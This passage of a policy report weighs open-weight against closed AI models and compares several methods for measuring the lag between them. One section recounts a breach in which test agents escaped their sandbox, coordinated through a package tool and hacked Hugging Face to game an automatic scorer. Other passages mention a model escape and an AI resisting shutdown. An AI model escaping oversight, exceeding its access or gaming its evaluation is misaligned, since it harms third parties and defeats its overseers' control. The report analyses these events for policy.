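| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation and power to block, with no binding federal safety standards | Depends on the government using its blocking power in time | Little, for the same reason |

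The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development almost at once, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If open models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, they would match today's best closed models about a year before those measures took effect.

Current American policy leaves a similar gap. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risk, but The Next Web reports that it does not so far cover open ones. The administration had not published the framework's text when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers as unclear.

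Rules elsewhere do cover open models, though with different aims. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the requirements of the AI Act, asks developers of both open and closed models to adopt basic safety measures before release, according to Özcan and colleagues. For open models, the code focuses on safeguards before release and clear documentation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also apply to both kinds of model, but they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

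### Cost, concentration of power and enforcement

Waiting shrinks a developer's lead if its rivals do not wait. If the United States leads China by six to nine months, as Sacks estimates, a 60-to-90-day pause would use up between about a fifth and half of that lead, and the law would require another pause for each new generation of models. Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, such as tighter controls on chips. Companies have also shown that they can slow down a little without a law. Besides Anthropic's delay, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. These pauses are some evidence that unilateral restraint is possible despite competition, but they lasted only weeks or months, and none of them required trailing developers to slow down.

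The weakest-link argument also tends to favour fewer developers. Each additional developer raises P in the formula, so the easiest way for a government to lower the risk is to let only a handful of companies build advanced systems. Those companies would gain a great deal of power, and they have a stake in what the rules say. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. A coalition of advocacy groups had already urged senators, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), to have government rather than AI companies set binding standards and to require independent audits.

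Giving government the power to block a model creates a different danger, since officials could use it to favour or punish particular companies. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

The software engineer Jake Gold would spread the power out instead. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, which Gold thinks would slow the race more effectively than Amodei's plan. It might, since a company that had to give away its best product would have less reason to spend billions on the next one. But the law would also remove system-level safeguards from every public model, making the leader's models as easy to misuse as anyone else's.

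Enforcement is the hardest problem, because a single developer outside the rules can publish a model for everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, addresses enforcement by borrowing from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, it proposes that governments track advanced chips, companies guard model weights against theft, and developers build in safeguards against misuse. For rival states it relies on deterrence, in which each state can threaten to sabotage another's bid for dominance. The plan could restrain a foreign government's secret project, but it is less clear that any state would risk a confrontation over a company that publishes a model online.

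Uren thinks the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors has already failed for hacking. He calls it "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.0 on a desktop computer. On policy more generally, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 465* that most thinking about AI safety assumes a small number of companies whose platforms others can intervene in, and that powerful open-weight models undo that assumption.

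Uren's evidence supports a narrower claim than his headline makes. He shows that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model and that open models make experts faster, but he accepts that criminals cannot simply ask an open model to run a fully automated campaign. Rules that delay a release could still lengthen the adaptation buffer for abilities that no open model yet has, including the most dangerous ones in biology, but that would matter only if people used the extra months to prepare.

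## The case for adapting to open models instead of containing them

Some people would spend less effort on stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading and more on making the world harder to harm. Others go further and argue that publishing weights adds little danger, or even protects people. The two positions often appear together, but a person can hold one without the other. Toner, for example, wants society to prepare for open models but is also glad they arrive late.

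### Why a fixed level of ability is hard to contain

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, bases her argument on the falling cost of matching any given level of AI ability. A government can track who is building the most capable systems by watching a few enormous computing clusters. But helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, and the hardware needed to run a model that capable shrinks over time. Toner says it often takes only a couple of years for a task to move from a world-class cluster to a high-end gaming chip.

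She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants but eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says that controlling even real nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and that the effort was enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

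Toner therefore wants people to prepare during the adaptation buffer, the period when they know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI. For hacking, this period is currently about half a year. She thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new capabilities private for a while, as closed companies already do. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Forecasting restricts nobody, but it only helps if governments act on it.

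### What adapting involves

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. They sort adaptive measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For example, the threat of prosecution might deter someone from attacking a hospital's computers, up-to-date software might keep an attacker out, and good backups would let the hospital recover.

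Toner's list of defenses against hacking includes training the operators of power grids and water systems, building the abilities of the best models into ordinary security products before attackers have them, and planning for recovery across the economy. For biology, she suggests screening orders at companies that make DNA, so that nobody can simply buy the genetic material of a dangerous virus. She also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

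A city government or a software firm can start on measures like these on its own, without depending on one treaty or one company. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe they can keep offensive AI out of the wrong hands.

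Patching is the best-understood way to adapt, but AI worsens one of its weaknesses. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave this task to the open-weight model GLM-5.3. For about $1,000 of computing, it built working attacks on recent versions of Firefox before users had the fix. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website, but defenders now have to write more patches and deliver them faster.

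Biology has no real equivalent of a software update. DNA screening stops only orders placed with companies that screen. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Amodei describes defence against a weaponised virus as a "multi-year operational task in the best case", citing the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. If a model that can help weaponise a virus becomes public after six months, most of the preparation must be done before anyone builds the model. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and says she does not like society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

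### Comparing a model with what is already available

People who think open release is tolerable usually argue from marginal risk. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define this as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost nothing if the same explanation is on the first page of search results. In symbols, if H is the expected harm, then

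marginal risk = H(with the open release) − H(without it)

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, the 2024 proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of the method. The assessor names the specific threat, estimates the risk that already exists without open models, and looks at the defences already in place. The assessor then gives evidence of the risk the release would add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty and assumptions. When Kapoor and Bommasani applied this method to earlier studies of disinformation, biological weapons, hacking, scams and fake intimate images, they found that most had not clearly measured the added risk. This does not show that the risk was small. They also expected assessments of the added risk to change as models and defences improved.

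Judging a model by the risk it adds to what is already available is a good way to avoid blaming AI for existing dangers, but the result depends heavily on the point of comparison. Suppose each new open model raises the expected yearly harm by 5 per cent over the last. No single release looks alarming, but after ten the harm is 63 per cent higher. Two developers could also each justify publishing a dangerous model because the other is about to publish one. A regulator would have to compare each release with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest rival to notice either problem.

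### Outside research and dependence on a few companies

Marginal risk leaves out the benefits of open models, some of which bear on safety. Some safety research needs access to weights, including some of UK AISI's own work on transparency, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Supporters also compare open models to Linux, the open-source operating system, whose users find and repair its flaws together. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can yet read a model's weights the way anyone can read and correct a line of Linux code.

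Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power (MIT Technology Review, summarised in *Media Monitor*, 2026). AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism" if the best models stay behind paywalls. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak. This showed that customers can lose access to a closed model through a decision by someone other than its developer.

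Microsoft organised an open letter in support of open weights, which 235 companies signed in July. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's claim that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", since they can be breached, misused or fail without outsiders noticing. Two signatories, Nvidia and Amazon, earn money when more people run models on their chips or servers. Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models to settle such questions.

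### The Hugging Face breach

An attack that same month became the main example used to argue for defenders' access to open models. The attackers were AI agents belonging to OpenAI, a closed developer, which was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws by itself. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that guard its public products, to measure the most the models could do. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which led the intrusion. The models had no direct internet access, only a tool called Artifactory for installing software packages.

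The agents used Artifactory as a message board to exchange tips, then reached the internet through a flaw in the software that its maker did not know about. OpenAI had several chances to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that about a month before 27 June, an internal team saw agents using the message board and going online. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue.

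Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' records. They counted 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. OpenAI had first said the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer that looked acceptable for any task without solving it as intended. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing those answers.

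The agents got in through a malicious dataset that ran their code when Hugging Face's systems processed it. They then collected credentials and moved through several of the company's computing clusters over a weekend. They ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

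Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, leaving its team with more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyze. The team first sent the records to leading models through commercial APIs. Because the records were full of real attack code, the providers' safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials left the company.

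Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing whose model had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

### Access for defenders

Delangue told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". He concluded that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open release is the fastest way to provide them. His business depends on open models. His company is more cautious in its written account, where it advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, and says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

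Papadatos's reply, reported by The Next Web, is that attackers move faster than defenders, so the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The breach does not settle this disagreement. GLM-5.2 read logs, a defensive job that a model some months behind the frontier could do well, but this does not show whether defenders would gain more than attackers from an open model that could carry out the break-in. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had already seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak.

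Trusted-access programmes, which give approved defenders models with fewer restrictions, partly solve the problem of refusals without publishing weights. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme. But defenders must be approved in advance, and nobody knows who the next victim will be. Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East says Anthropic's equivalent, Project Glasswing, has roughly 150 member organisations and that most of the developing world has no route into it. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to defend itself with whatever is publicly available. Trusted access also leaves the victim sending stolen passwords to an outside company in the middle of an attack.

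Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, gives a more general reason to expect wide access to favour defence. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, so they have less to gain. The argument is plausible for large technology companies but weaker for a hospital, which did not write its software and may have no one to install fixes. Saxe also concedes that attackers can remove the safety training from open models, making them more useful for attacks than closed ones, so much of his argument supports offering strong closed models widely, with monitoring.

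### When the added risk stops being small

Several supporters of open models have conceded that their case depends on how capable the models are. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026 because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and the company wanted to test it and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks gives others very little time to prepare, but the delay makes it hard to argue that the release added no risk.

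Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and is a prominent advocate of open models, argued that an accidental release of Claude Mythos's weights in April would have left the world "more or less fine", because GLM-5.3 had reached similar ability and little had visibly changed a month later. A wave of critical software flaws that people called Black October followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software. Earlier in the year, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had called the delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models "a total blessing". So this defence of open release relies on closed developers reaching new capabilities first, as the leader-only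 view does.

The concession is much larger in biology. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* gives a rough guess of about 100,000 expected deaths a year from open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It still argues that the benefits are greater, because open models would probably reduce larger risks later, above all the loss of control over AI. It does not recommend releasing such models, but it advises people focused on existential risk not to campaign against their release. This position depends on the estimate of the later benefit, which is far harder to check than the estimate of deaths.

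A workable threshold would be the point at which a model lets people do serious harm that they could not do with existing tools, and defending against that harm will take longer than the lag. The marginal risk is no longer small past that point. Hacking models may have reached it in 2026 for organisations that are slow to patch. A model that helped amateurs build a pandemic virus would be well past it.

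### Misaligned systems

Most of this case concerns people who misuse AI. Kapoor and Bommasani define marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, so their calculation excludes harm that a system causes in pursuit of its own aims. Toner says her argument does not cover an AI takeover. She writes that societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none with machines more capable than people. Bernardi and colleagues' framework is broader than hers and includes loss of control to AI decision-makers among its examples.

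The Hugging Face breach gives some evidence that ordinary defences can work against AI agents that no human told to attack. Monitoring caught the intrusion, and the staff closed the flaw and replaced the stolen credentials. Making a network harder to break into protects it from misaligned systems as well as criminals. But these agents were trying to get a better score on a test. A system trying to avoid shutdown, with copies on machines that nobody supervises, would be harder to get rid of. Patches and vaccines would not help much if that system was working for an organisation that trusted it.

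Astral Codex Ten predicts that defenders will keep their advantage over dangerous open models even after the lag has run out, but only if the closed models are aligned. In July 2026, a leading closed developer's system escaped, and the developer took a week to find out. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also broke into real systems during pre-release testing.

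## How far open models trail on general ability

A strategy that relies on one leading developer can work for at most as long as open models lag behind closed ones. Measurements of this lag made in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Most of the variation comes from differences in the tests used and in what counted as catching up.

### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has published several estimates of this lag. Its main estimates start by putting all models on one scale. This is difficult because developers often report results on different benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and the ones used in 2023 are easy for current models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a solution similar to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch calls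 the resulting scale the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The three are related by

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, but only 59 per cent on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. Epoch fits capability, difficulty and slope to all the scores at once, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent, because a score near 0 or 100 per cent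 gives little information about a model's ability.

An ECI score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Suppose two models are eight points apart and a benchmark's difficulty lies halfway between them. If the benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope, the stronger model should score about 70 per cent and the weaker one about 30. With WeirdML's slope, the scores should be about 58 and 42. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of a model's METR time horizon, the length of task it can finish about half the time. If that still holds, a model eight points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

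To turn scores into a lag, Epoch went through every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

1. It found the open-weight model with the highest ECI available on that day.
2. It looked back for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that open model.
3. It counted the days between the two dates.
4. It averaged the results over the whole period.

The estimated lag depends heavily on how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. To allow for error, Epoch redrew its benchmark scores at random many times, with repeats allowed, and refitted the index each time. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat an older closed model in at least 5 per cent of these refits. This gave an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 points. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly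 higher, the lag rose to six months.

The measured lag of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April, depends on whether small score differences count. The model scored 151.6 in Epoch's May data. The closed frontier passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), so if any higher score counts, Kimi K2.6 was just over six months behind on 28 May. But the 2-point difference is within the range of error. If Kimi K2.6 counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro and with the GPT-5.2 models that OpenAI released in December, the lag is measured from 5 February, when stronger models came out, and is under four months.

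Epoch AI's earlier estimate, published in October 2025, covered the period from January 2023. Epoch measured how long open models took to match closed ones at each level of ability, then averaged over those levels instead of over days. It reported a lag of around three months (3.5 on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3) and a gap in scores of 7 points. Given that interval and the change of method, the rise from three months to four is only weak evidence that open models fell further behind. The lag also varied widely over the period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model.

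There is another way to get months from the same data. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A gap of 8 points is then

8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years, or nearly seven months

The frontier rose by only 6 points a year among earlier models, and at that rate the same gap would have equaled a 16-month lag. A lag measured in months can therefore shrink because closed models are improving faster, even if open models are no closer in ability.

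The same data supports lags of four, six and nearly seven months. The four-month figure counts every close comparison in favour of open models, so six or seven months is a better central estimate. Anyone scheduling a defence should still plan for four, because being ready too early does less harm than being ready too late.

### Separate benchmarks and private questions

*How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, measures the lag separately on each of 17 benchmarks. It sets a series of threshold scores for each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and records the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The study has about 110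 such measurements.

Open models trailed by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions are unpublished and therefore harder to train on. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The researchers suspect that open developers leave some test questions in their training data, tune their models to do well on public tests, or both. Epoch AI also cites the larger gap on private benchmarks as a reason its own estimate of the lag may be too short.

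The threshold method also produces longer lags than Epoch's. A strong new open model often crosses several thresholds at once, including some that closed models crossed long before, and the study counts each of those gaps. One measurement for Kimi K2.5 is about ten months. The researchers told a commenter that this model was less than ten months behind the frontier, but had closed a gap that had been open for that long. Epoch counts only the distance to the nearest closed model that the open one has matched. The figure of eight to ten months is therefore the average time that gaps stay open before open models close them, and it overstates how far back one has to go to find a closed model as good as the best open one.

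The researchers describe other weaknesses in the data. A single independent tester ran every model under comparable conditions for only six of the 17 benchmarks, and many of the older scores came from the models' developers. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which measurements to reject because an important model was missing, and the researchers overruled it only to keep measurements it had rejected. All three reasoning benchmarks are private, so subject matter could explain some of the difference between public and private results.

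The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, made the same comparison within one subject, software engineering. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June, which CAISI thought was probably the most capable open model at that time. CAISI fitted an index to 15 benchmarks and 35 models, using the same statistical theory as Epoch. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025.

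SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, tests whether a model can fix reported faults in well-known software projects. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

| Score (per cent) | GLM-5.2 (open) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 |
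| PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 60.7 |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 percentage points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on the private PortBench. Z.ai had described its model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Training to the public test may explain part of this, but the tests also measure different strengths, since Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and trailed it by 17 points on PortBench. One private benchmark is also a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

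### Different lags for the same model

GLM-5.2 is useful for comparing methods because several people measured it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) looks for the first closed model to score at least as high as GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The last row of the table applies the strict rule to Epoch's published scores.

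| Method | First closed model at that level | Lag when GLM-5.2 came out |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI's index | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| ECI, strict rule | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | About 7 months |

Every row covers the same model and release date, so the twofold difference in lag comes from the choice of tests and how each index weighs them. Small year-to-year changes in the lag may therefore not be real, particularly when the figures come from different indexes.

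CAISI's and Epoch's estimates of the lag differ mostly because of the model chosen. In the spring of 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch's average for the same period was four months. But DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 on Epoch's index, below Kimi K2.6, another open model. The first closed model to beat DeepSeek's score was GPT-5, from August 2025. By the strict rule, Epoch's scores put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight and a half months behind, close to CAISI's figure.

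### Estimates from the autumn of 2026

Open models gained ground in the second half of the year. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI introduced in July, scored 157.3 on the ECI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap to the closed frontier on 1 September at five points, or a little over four months at 14 points a year. Mozilla also used METR's data to compare the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete, and found a lag of about 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open software and calls this calculation a simplified reproduction, but the result is close to Epoch's average from the spring.

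Tests of a single skill gave longer lags. In a September test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models answered questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open models trailed by about seven months, and the best scores had risen from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. In October, Epoch estimated a lag of six to seven months for hacking.

Then Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 23 October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model had scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and two points above the next three closed models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the same score and lists the ten tests behind it, which range from command-line work to scientific programming. The model was still closed at that point, available only through Moonshot AI's service. The company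 published the weights on 4 November.

The newest estimate, from 3 December, is in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index rather than its Intelligence Index, because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions. For each major open model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded its score.

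| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights became public |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The shortest of these lags, 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the source of the two-month figure at the low end of the range. But a lag on release day is always a low point, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. By 3 December the lag had reached 93 days. Epoch's lags are longer partly because its daily average includes these waiting periods.

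Amazon Ergo, published on 1 December, was the best American open model on this index, about three months behind the best Chinese one. American rules on publishing weights would therefore directly cover only models about six months behind the frontier, not the Chinese model that was three months behind.

A short lag is easy to over-interpret. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on one index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. The article made this forecast partly as a joke, warned that a single benchmark gives an incomplete picture, and repeated the analysis for 18 benchmarks. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the lag was three months.

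These lags concern the largest open models, which few people can run at home. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. In 2025 Epoch estimated that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the frontier within a year. A well-funded group that can rent servers gets a capability months before an individual with a gaming computer.

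### Looking backward and looking forward

If the best open model today is as good as the best closed model of six months ago, the backward-looking lag is six months. The forward-looking lag is the time until an open model matches today's best closed model, and nobody can know it before that happens. For o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the forward-looking lag turned out to be 4.3 months on the thresholds that DeepSeek's R1 later crossed.

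A leader-only strategy depends on the forward-looking lag, because the lead L in the condition T < L is also measured forward from the leader's first dangerous system. The backward-looking lag is a good substitute only if the lag is steady. If every open developer stopped work tomorrow, the backward-looking lag measured today would still be six months, but no open model would ever match today's closed models. If an open developer matched the frontier next week, six months would greatly overstate the forward-looking lag.

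Averaging only the gaps that open models have already ended, and dating each gap by its closed model, would make recent lags look too short. For closed models that are two months old, the average would include only those that an open model matched within two months. The LessWrong study avoids this by dating each gap by the open model that ended it, so its figures for different years are comparable. However, this method measures only the backward-looking lag.

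Some forward-looking lags from 2026 are now roughly known. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on the Progress Index, and its weights became public on 4 November, so the lag for that level of general ability was at most 148 days. No open model has yet matched Claude Fable 5.2, which led the closed models on 3 December with 368 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337, so that lag is still growing.

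### The lead of one company

These estimates compare open models with the best closed model from any company, so one careful company's lead over open models may be much smaller than the estimated lag. Of the 13 models that set a new record on the ECI between September 2024 and August 2026, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic.

Kimi K3's lag depends on which developer is the careful leader. OpenAI had passed its score with GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March 2026, more than four months before Kimi K3. If the careful leader had been Anthropic, the lead would have been only seven weeks, counted from the release of Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and the two models' scores (157.7 and 157.3) are effectively tied. Epoch's list excludes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users in the spring, and counting it would lengthen Anthropic's lead. Even so,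 seven weeks is very little time to turn a lead in generally available models into protection.

### What makes the measured lag too short or too long

| Influence | Effect on the measured lag | Estimates most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Open developers train towards published tests | Too short | Public benchmarks and indexes built largely on them |
| Closed developers hold back their best models | Too short | All of them |
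| Ties count as catching up | Shorter | Epoch's three and four months |
| Companies that host open models run them badly | Too long | Private benchmarks |
| Closed developers have seen some of the questions | Too long | FrontierMath and ARC-AGI in the LessWrong study |
| Testers run more closed models than open ones | Too long | The threshold method |
| New open models close old gaps | Longer | The threshold method |

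Poor hosting can make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is. People who run these benchmarks do not want to send their questions to a developer that might keep them, so they often use other companies to host Chinese open models. Those hosts sometimes introduce faults that slightly weaken the model, and testers may not notice. CAISI avoided this by downloading GLM-5.2's weights and running the model on its own cloud servers, and it checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. GLM-5.2 still did badly on PortBench, so poor hosting cannot explain the whole difference between public and private tests.

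Closed developers' exposure to test questions could make the lag look longer than it is, the opposite effect of training on public tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. ARC-AGI's supposedly private questions pass through closed developers' own services whenever someone tests their models. If either kind of exposure helped closed models, those models would have crossed thresholds too early. The number of models tested also matters. The first model over a threshold has often had a lucky result, so testing more closed models than open ones on a benchmark gives closed models more chances to be lucky.

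Good benchmark scores may also not carry over to ordinary work. The LessWrong researchers speculate that the gap is larger on real tasks than on private benchmarks, because the big closed companies have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) compare open and closed models era by era, since a fixed set of benchmarks suits some periods better than others. They write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, although the LessWrong study found the smallest gap at its release. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different, because both can do many of the coding and agent tasks that businesses now pay for. By that standard, the lag narrowed in 2026, even if some benchmark estimates suggest it grew.

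About six months is a reasonable estimate of the lag in general ability in mid-2026. It matches both CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 and Epoch's strict average. Most of the evidence suggests that the backward-looking figures of two to four months are too short and that the eight to ten months on private benchmarks is too long. The lag was probably shorter by the end of the year, but the evidence for that comes mainly from the Artificial Analysis indexes, which also gave the shortest lag for GLM-5.2.

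### What would settle the number

A better measurement would use private questions, with one tester running every major model in the same way soon after its release and using downloaded weights for open models. The benchmark would have to be hard enough to separate the best models and stay in use for years. The LessWrong researchers say they found only a few benchmarks with good coverage of open and closed models, a long record and directly comparable results. CAISI's procedure comes closest to this standard, but PortBench is the only private test among the nine benchmarks in its table of GLM-5.2's abilities. Testing Kimi K3.1 Pro on PortBench would quickly show whether the 64-day lag holds on questions its developer has not seen.

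To measure the forward-looking lag, the tester would choose the thresholds in advance and record when the first closed and the first open model crossed each one. The calculation would have to include thresholds that no open model has crossed yet. If a closed model crossed one of these five months ago, the lag there is at least five months. Medical researchers do the same for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, counting their survival as at least the time so far.

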